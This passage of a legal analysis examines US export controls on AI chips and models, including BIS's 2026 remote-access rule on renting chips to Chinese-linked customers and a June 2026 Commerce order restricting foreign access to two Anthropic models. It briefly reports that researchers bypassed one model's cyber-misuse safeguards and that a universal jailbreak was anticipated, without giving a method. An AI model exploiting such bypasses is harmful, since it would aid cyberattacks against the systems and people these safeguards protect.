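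BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the older requirement had remained in force throughout, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the year in between as an opening created by the Commerce Department, and notes that nobody knows how many chips were shipped through it. BIS did not make data centres switch off the chips they had received. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to consider whether to disclose past shipments voluntarily.

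BIS gave no comparable guidance on weights. The Diffusion Rule created the control on them, ECCN 4E091, and there was no earlier license requirement for weights. Under BIS's reasoning about chips, the promise not to enforce therefore seems to have suspended the whole control, even for a developer sending closed weights to Beijing. Other restrictions still applied to such a transfer, including those on weapons programmes and on named companies.

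In early 2026, an American developer that wanted to store a closed frontier model in India, to serve customers there faster, needed a license unless it met the security conditions of the AIA exception. BIS had said it would not enforce this requirement, so a developer could have saved money by ignoring the conditions. A cautious developer would still have had a reason to meet them, because the rule had not been repealed and a later administration might have taken a different view of what happened in 2026. The main sign during this period that the government still wanted authority over finished models was the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

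### Training models for Chinese companies

BIS did address AI training when it announced the rescission, in a policy statement on using advanced chips to train models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the statement as one of three documents that BIS issued with the announcement. The other two were the guidance on Huawei's chips and advice to companies on how to spot chip diversion.

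BIS used the policy statement to explain how existing restrictions on helping with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to AI training, without creating a new license requirement. A chip seller might need a license to supply a foreign cloud company if the seller knew that the company would train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would serve one of those purposes. A data centre that already had the chips might need a license before using them for such training. US persons who helped with the training in other ways could also need permission. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* notes that companies could ask BIS to authorize a particular transaction, and risked civil or criminal penalties if they went ahead without required authorization.

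The knowledge requirement limited the statement's reach. A Malaysian data centre that rented 2,000 chips to a Chinese company for a chatbot had no reason to think it was helping with military intelligence, even if the Chinese military later used the same chatbot. The statement discouraged the most reckless providers but did not affect ordinary commercial renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in neighbouring countries then grew to serve Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them abroad.

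### What the November 2026 rule removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that trade in its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order had changed the government's term. According to the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads that unusual credit as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

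Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removes ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule also removes the AIA exception, the exception for small quantities of chips, and the special approval for foreign data centres. BIS almost certainly removed red flag 28 too, which warned cloud companies that help train controlled models. It announced that it was rescinding the "other regulatory changes" made by the Diffusion Rule, and it amended Part 732 of the EAR, which contains the red flags. Even if the wording of red flag 28 survived, it refers to a category of model that no longer exists.

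BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). One is an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips, which keeps a chip under US authority even when a Taiwanese factory sells it directly to a Malaysian data centre. Without that scope, BIS would have little basis for telling the data centre whom it may serve.

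BIS did not replace the controls on model weights that it removed. The new rule is meant to stop certain companies from training and running advanced models, which BIS fears could lead to harms such as better weapons and cyberattacks. The rule controls the chips, their end use and their destination, but it does not require a license to export a finished model.

### The new limit on renting

The restriction on renting is in new section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The restriction covers data centres in any foreign country. BIS has applied the same headquarters-or-parent test to chip sales since 2023.

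BIS adds up the computing power that all such customers receive from one data centre and from any "linked" data centres that share work with it as a single pool. A digital connection is enough to link them. A provider therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two buildings that operate together.

The word "for" in section 744.24 extends the control to some customers that aren't Chinese. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the control covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia to build a model for a company in Shenzhen, and the data centre's operator knows this, the chips need a license. The destination of the finished model matters here only in deciding whether somebody may supply the chips.

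Companies that sell chips and servers must do most of the compliance work. A seller must now get information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A seller that ships chips without a license must also notify the buyer that serving covered customers above the limit would need BIS's permission, and keep a record of the notice.

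The data centre has duties whether or not it imported the chips. If it starts serving covered customers above the limit after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the data centre must get a license for it. Data centres that were already serving such customers had 90 days to get a license (until 17 February 2027, by the calculation in Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)) or "face future export restrictions".

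BIS will decide applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling the same chips to the same companies, which A&O Shearman describes as a presumption of denial for most sales. A Chinese company that could not get a license to buy 2,000 advanced chips might still get permission to rent them, although BIS has said little about what would persuade it.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the party relying on the exemption reports the details to BIS. These systems only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the next clip on a video app. A system that also generates text or images, or incorporates a model that does, does not qualify. Many companies now build generative models into their recommender systems, so the exemption may cover fewer systems each year. It is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a recommender system during the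 day and train a language model at night.

This rule would have made things harder for the Chinese company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025. If its rented servers held H100s, their capacity was more than three times the limit. Checking the customer's address would have led only to the company's Malaysian entity, but checking who controlled that entity might have led to China. The data centre had itself asked for the entity, so it could hardly have claimed not to know whom it was serving.

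BIS also added a license requirement based only on destination. It covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. No license is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a license under the destination rule and still need one to rent them to a Chinese customer.

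### How much computing the limit allows

National Law Review lists the H100's TPP as 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100, or its 95th server of eight. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed to reach the limit. It takes 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and four of Nvidia's largest racks exceed it.

The January 2025 control on weights began at 10^26 operations. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100, the time that 758 chips would need for such a run is

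10^26 ÷ (758 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.5 years.

For the same TPP, a cluster can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A developer that trained entirely in 8 bits might finish in a little over five years, but the model would still be far out of date by then.

BIS has therefore set the limit far below what a company needs to train a frontier model, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a buyer could have imported each year under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities. But in about four months, 758 rented chips could perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3. They could also run a trained model with 10^12 parameters for roughly 1.3 million people a day, at the 10,000 tokens per person assumed earlier.

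A low limit makes more sense if BIS wants to restrict running models as well as training them, and BIS mentions both. It also helps account for customers who split their business among several providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, without taking any of them over the limit, provided the data centres had few other Chinese customers. To train one model on all the chips, though, the company would have to connect the sites, and BIS could then argue that they were linked.

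The limit applies to the speed of the chips, regardless of how long the customer keeps them, so it can give odd results. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s for one week, it gets about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and the data centre needs a license. If it rents 700 for a year, it gets about 8.8 × 10^24, some 18 times as many, and the data centre does not need one under section 744.24. A limit based on total operations would track the risk better, but the data centre would have to keep measuring each customer's use, whereas a capacity limit only requires it to know how many chips it has rented out.

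### Whether the old rules already covered renting

BIS claims that some of these rentals had needed a license all along. The October 2023 rule covered chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS asserts that this phrase always covered chips delivered to such a company, chips the company had bought for use elsewhere, and chips in a data centre where the company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises anyone who violated the requirement under this reading to submit a voluntary disclosure.

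This older restriction and the new one can each apply where the other does not. If a small data centre with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, the rented capacity is under a million TPP, far below the new limit. But the Chinese company is the primary user, so on BIS's reading whoever exported the chips for that use needed a license. If a large data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to the same company, the company's share is only ten percent, but the rented capacity is almost 16 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies.

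BIS has a reasonable argument about the word "for". If a seller ships servers to Johor because a company in Hangzhou has paid for them, it is supplying them for the Hangzhou company in the ordinary sense of the word. Shipping the servers is an export, so BIS can ask whom they are for and still be consistent with its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which held that renting out computing power is not an export.

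The claim about remote users is harder to accept. A rule that depends on the use of half of a data centre's computing power must state that threshold, and BIS appears to have stated it only in 2026. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS had also warned cloud companies about Chinese customers whose models would serve weapons or military intelligence. That warning would have been strangely incomplete if supplying chips for any Chinese company's majority use had already required a license.

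Practitioners and legislators had mostly understood the law differently. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that data centres were free to offer remote access to restricted countries before this rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" such access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable". In June 2026, two members of the House introduced a bill on the premise that customers of concern could still rent computing power they could not buy.

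A court might well refuse to punish a company for failing to guess BIS's reading. But a chip seller that depends on BIS for future licenses may prefer to disclose an old shipment rather than argue about it, so BIS can benefit from the claim without winning a case on it.

### Where the finished model stands now

Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, the United States controls the supply of chips and asks who will use them, but no entry on the control list covers a trained model's weights. The table shows how the two rules treat the same transactions, leaving aside restrictions on weapons, military users and named companies.

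| Transaction | January 2025 control on weights | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer sends closed frontier weights from Texas to a company in Beijing | License, with a presumption of denial | No listed license requirement |
| An Indonesian company trains a closed frontier model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and sends the weights to Jakarta | License, with a presumption of denial | No license for the weights |
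| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and trains a model with 10^25 operations | No license for the weights | License for supplying the chips |
| The same subsidiary rents the same number of chips in Texas for the same training | No license for the weights | No license |

In the first case, the weights are still of US origin and subject to the EAR, so BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter before the transfer. The weights no longer have their own entry and probably fall into the residual class, EAR99. The Indonesian company's weights were subject to the EAR only because of section 734.9(l). Without that provision, the EAR generally does not cover a model trained and kept abroad, even if it covers every chip in the cluster.

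BIS gained in the third case. The 2025 control on weights would not have covered a model of that size, and to enforce it on a larger one, BIS would have had to find out how many operations the training had taken. Section 744.24 instead depends on facts that appear in ordinary business records, such as who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it pays for. Governments in the region may also begin to collect some of this information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister had recently announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

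BIS's authority under the rule ends when the rental ends. If a Chinese company finished training a model in January 2027 and downloaded it, BIS could punish a data centre that had lacked the necessary license, but no listed control would cover what the company did with the file. The rule also does not help when an American or Indonesian developer trains a model lawfully and somebody later sells or steals the weights. BIS had designed the 2025 control partly for those cases. Without it, the government is relying on developers to keep their weights closed for their own reasons, as most have so far done.

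### BIS's authority and the bill in Congress

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, but it does not mention remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the law, so BIS could require licenses and impose penalties when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version.

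The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. The firm finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, because the rule seems to regulate a service as well as goods.

BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. The EAR already define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use within one foreign country, and a data centre that switches from Thai customers to Chinese ones has arguably changed the end use of its chips. BIS has also long attached conditions to exports. The old APP exception for computers prohibited remote use by certain nationals, and that required no new statute. Support for a bill doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have.

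These replies are strongest for chips exported after 19 November 2026, when the seller must warn the buyer of the condition. They are weaker for a data centre that bought its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since. It has exported nothing and its end use has not changed, yet BIS wants it to obtain a license within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition such a license would lift. BIS threatens to restrict future exports, which it could probably do anyway, so the demand may work as a warning even if it is not legally binding.

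A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the procedure that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. The question may first reach a court when a company defends itself against a penalty, and few foreign data centres that still want to buy Nvidia chips would risk one.

The Senate could remove most of the doubt by passing the bill before the congressional term ended in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to start again. The bill would also have given BIS a power it did not claim in November. Section 744.24 applies to exports, and chips installed in Texas have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the section does not cover renting from an American data centre. A Chinese company that would need a licensed provider in Johor could therefore rent from a provider in Dallas that needs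 no license. The House bill of June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, was aimed at American providers, but IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a much weaker measure that would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

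## The June 2026 order on access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026, while BIS was still declining to enforce its control on closed weights, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before making Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

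Commerce now required a license for querying the models over the internet, as Anthropic's customers had been doing. The Diffusion Rule had left such use unrestricted, and under BIS's opinions on cloud computing, remote use of a program was not an export.

### From the first letter to the third

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

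Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce did not publish it, but Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted the main sentence in a story News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required an individual license before any export (including deemed exports), reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

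Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A French engineer with a green card would not have needed a license to use Fable 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa would have. Read literally, the requirement also covered an American who opened the app in Paris, because Paris is a foreign destination, but Anthropic described the order as covering only foreign nationals.

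The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, and a business customer may have staff from several countries. Mistakes could also have led to penalties. Lutnick threatened both criminal and civil ones, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation. Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access along with everyone else.

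On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 U.S. institutions, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

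For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards without a license but still needed one for the version with more safeguards. This makes more sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who was using the model, since it knew which organisations it had approved but could not know who Fable 5's users were.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that a license was no longer required, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

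### What remained in July

Some restrictions on Mythos 5 remained after Commerce lifted the license requirement. In the second half of July, National Law Review reported that only approved US institutions could use the model. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government to add more partners, including some abroad. These restrictions may be why S&P Global (2026) described the order in mid-July as only "partially reversed". Under export law, Commerce had reversed the whole order. The remaining restrictions came from Anthropic's arrangement with the government and from its own policy, since it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

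To get the controls lifted, Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Steptoe likewise describes the return of Fable 5 as conditional. Commerce thus kept some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built, although the license requirement had covered only Mythos and Fable.

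### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026, reprinted by Mondaq). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the 2018 Act and lets Commerce put interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain the item.

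Section 4817 is the better basis for a worldwide requirement because it is not tied to particular countries. It also fits a requirement imposed by letter, since its examples of interim controls include informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

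Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global, his reason was that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through BIS's licensing process, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. Kessler is probably right that those departments need not approve every is-informed letter, but he did not address the earlier step in section 4817, in which the agencies identify the technology.

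In November 2018, BIS asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. The government might cite that request, but it would be a weak basis for controlling two particular models more than seven years later. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

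Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have taken a more orderly route by publishing technical thresholds under 0Y521, its holding category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Any developer could then have checked whether its own model was covered. BIS used the category in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

Section 744.22(b) does not require the government to identify a technology first, so BIS can use it quickly. The difficulty is its limited reach, although it does cover the risk of diversion through indirect routes. For example, if a distributor in Dubai was likely to resell an item to Chinese military intelligence, BIS could require a license for the sale to Dubai.

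The government could extend that argument to online accounts, which are much easier to disguise than shipments. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of accessing Claude through fraudulent accounts. If an account that appears to belong to a designer in Lisbon could be a front for Chinese intelligence, there is some risk of diversion in every country.

This argument works for unverified accounts, but it works badly for a British bank with a signed contract and worse for a Canadian employed by Anthropic. All exports of a model, to every country and every foreign person, are also hard to describe as "specific exports". Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent". Lutnick weakened the argument further in his second letter. By exempting the foreign employees of approved organisations, he accepted that many foreign users posed no unacceptable risk.

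Commerce therefore needed section 4817 for the order's worldwide scope and section 744.22(b) for its speed. A court might have upheld part of the order, such as a license requirement for unverified foreign accounts, under section 744.22(b) alone. Neither provision alone seems sufficient to support the whole order.

### Technology and release

Under the 2018 Act, technology is information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. The EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The most likely candidate is software for breaking into computers, but people wrote plenty of it before either model existed. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word was almost certainly not chosen with chatbots in mind.

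The government can cite BIS's January 2025 classification of model weights as technology. But weights are a file that one person can send to another, and according to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Whether a model counts as technology or software matters mainly for section 4817, which concerns technologies. Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, including software. A model that an American company trains and runs in the United States must count as one or the other, or there would be nothing for export law to control.

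Even if the model is a controlled item, export controls apply only if someone exports it. Answering a query would count as a release only if the answer revealed controlled technology. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula receives the corrected formula, which reveals nothing about the model's weights or architecture and would not let her run the model or build another one. The three BIS opinions on cloud computing support this view, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the agency's website. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use.

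BIS's 2014 opinion did not rule out treating an answer that contains controlled technology as an export. But the controlled item would then be the answer, whereas Commerce required a license for the model itself, whether a user wanted chip designs or a recipe. Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models generally. That may well have been the motive, but Lutnick did not limit the license requirement to such outputs.

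The law fits Anthropic's own engineers better. The deemed-export rule already covers access to source code, so Commerce would have needed no new legal theory to require licenses for foreign staff who can open the model's source code. Those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

Anthropic might have argued that it could keep serving foreign customers without a license because it was not exporting the models to them. The sentence Bloomberg quoted refers to exports and transfers of the models but does not mention access. With criminal penalties possible, few companies would have relied on that reading. Lutnick's second letter suggests that Commerce, at least, would have rejected it. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes his finding that safeguards were adequate to let certain partners "access the Claude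 Mythos 5 Model". He evidently believed that the first letter had restricted access.

### When delivery means use

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model. In terms of a delivery test, the order treated each answer as a delivery of the whole model, and the user's nationality could decide whether Anthropic needed a license. The table compares the order with the January 2025 control, assuming the models took at least 10^26 operations to train.

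| What happens | January 2025 control on weights | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American in Ohio asks Fable 5 a question | No license | No license |
| A Canadian in Toronto asks the same question | No license | License |
| A French engineer on a temporary visa asks it at Anthropic's office in San Francisco | No license | License |
| Anthropic copies the weights to its own server in Ireland | No license, if the server meets the security conditions | License |
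| A Canadian in Toronto queries a rival's equally capable model | No license | No license |

In the last row, the Canadian's query needs no license because an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it.

The fourth row may have had some practical importance, because Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If any of them ran the model in a data centre outside the United States, the weights had crossed a border, and requiring a license for that copy would have been ordinary export control.

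Commerce could have resumed enforcing ECCN 4E091 that June, because BIS had not yet formally removed it. National Law Review observes that Commerce could have done so without a new rule or notice. Enforcement would not have affected Fable 5's foreign users, however, because the entry controlled the movement of weights, and the model's weights were not being moved.

Commerce had tried another way of controlling weights in January 2026, when it began considering licenses to export H200-class chips to China case by case. According to National Law Review, one condition was that cloud companies commit not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. To detect a breach, Commerce would have to learn that somebody had copied a file. In June, Anthropic stopped the use of its models the same evening it received the letter, because every query ran through systems it controlled.

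The government can withdraw access after allowing it, which is an advantage over a control on weights, because a government that licenses a sale of weights cannot get them back if it changes its mind. Commerce could also restore access when it was satisfied, and it did so within three weeks.

The approach works only if the developer has kept the weights private, because a letter ordering it to cut off foreign users would accomplish little if the weights were already online. The model must also be subject to the EAR, which generally would not cover a model that a French company trained and ran in France. If the company moved the model to a server in Virginia to serve American customers faster, the model would become subject to the EAR, and by Lutnick's reasoning the company might need a license to answer questions from Paris.

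### Whether the danger justified the order

Lutnick told Anthropic that the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald. He gave no evidence in the letter. Anthropic said the government had supplied no written evidence and had only described a possible bypass verbally. Administration officials also thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, Axios reports. In his testimony, Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk.

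The government had better arguments than the ones it made in public. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had also said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who read those statements could treat even a minor failure of the safeguards as a warning and stop foreign access while specialists checked. Customers would lose a few weeks of work during a pause, whereas a foreign intelligence service could keep using the flaws it found for years.

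Anthropic replied that this bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, Chinese intelligence did not need Fable 5 to find them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

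The government's testers also seem to have considered the safeguards strong. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The case for an emergency order looks weak if CAISI held that view of the original safeguards before 12 June, but a short pause for testing is easier to defend if it reached that view only afterwards.

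Nationality was a poor guide to the danger in either case. An American criminal could have used the bypass without anyone needing a license, while a British hospital's security team could not have used Fable 5 at all. Commerce restricted access by nationality because export law gives it power over foreign access but not over sales to Americans at home. Anthropic's decision to shut the models off for everyone hid this weakness by making the export restriction work more like a product recall.

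### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so one of its customers brought the first court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion's software developers included Canadians working from Canada. Lutnick was among the defendants, and Anthropic was not a party.

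Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists three laws that Legion accused the government of exceeding: the 2018 Act; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign commerce in an emergency; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the procedure for most federal rules. Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

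Legion's argument about classification was weaker than it sounds, because BIS can use an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b) to require a license for any item subject to the EAR, even one without its own entry. Legion would have done better to argue that access is not an export. The 2018 Act's exemption for export control decisions was an obstacle to the claim about procedure. Legion's best claim was probably that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him.

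Legion would also have had to show that the government caused its losses, since the letter was addressed to Anthropic. Legion said in its complaint that Anthropic had taken "no independent action" and had only obeyed the government under threat. That was true for the Canadian developers but less clear for Legion's American staff, because Lutnick had not required Anthropic to cut off the Americans.

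In *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI or another developer. The court never considered the question. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims within about a week of the order's withdrawal. The complaint had been on file for two weeks, and the government normally has 60 days to answer. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to reporters when Legion sued, so the government's legal defence of the order remains unknown.

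### Allies and customers

Allied governments had no warning they could act on. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the letter's wording, its staff then needed an American licence to use the model. Axios reports that losing both models weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The approved list of 26 June did not help most allies because, according to Anthropic, the organisations on it were American ones that run or protect critical infrastructure.

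French President Emmanuel Macron raised the problem at a lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit in June. National Law Review quotes him warning that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific.

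Foreign customers can protect themselves against losing access by using models they can download. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, and promised to publish its weights. National Law Review warns that Chinese models carry their own risks, including legal ones for companies subject to US export rules. Even so, a US order restricting access would not cut off a bank in Frankfurt that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, so such orders affect fewer customers as more of them switch.

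Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. With such checks, a future order could block only foreigners and let Americans keep their access. Users would have to identify themselves to ask a chatbot a question, and the government would find a similar order easier to issue because it would disrupt fewer voters.

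### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The order did not require anyone to get a license. S&P Global reports that officials and developers could also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early.

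Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. If both accounts are right, cooperating before the release did not protect the company from a restriction three days after it.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order. The prospect of BIS using those tools makes the framework considerably less voluntary than its text suggests, though no court has ruled that BIS may use them on a model's users.

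*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so without needing a letter. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it began by giving access to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and, according to Axios, said such reviews were not sustainable.

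## Storage and delivery tests in other countries' law and in treaties

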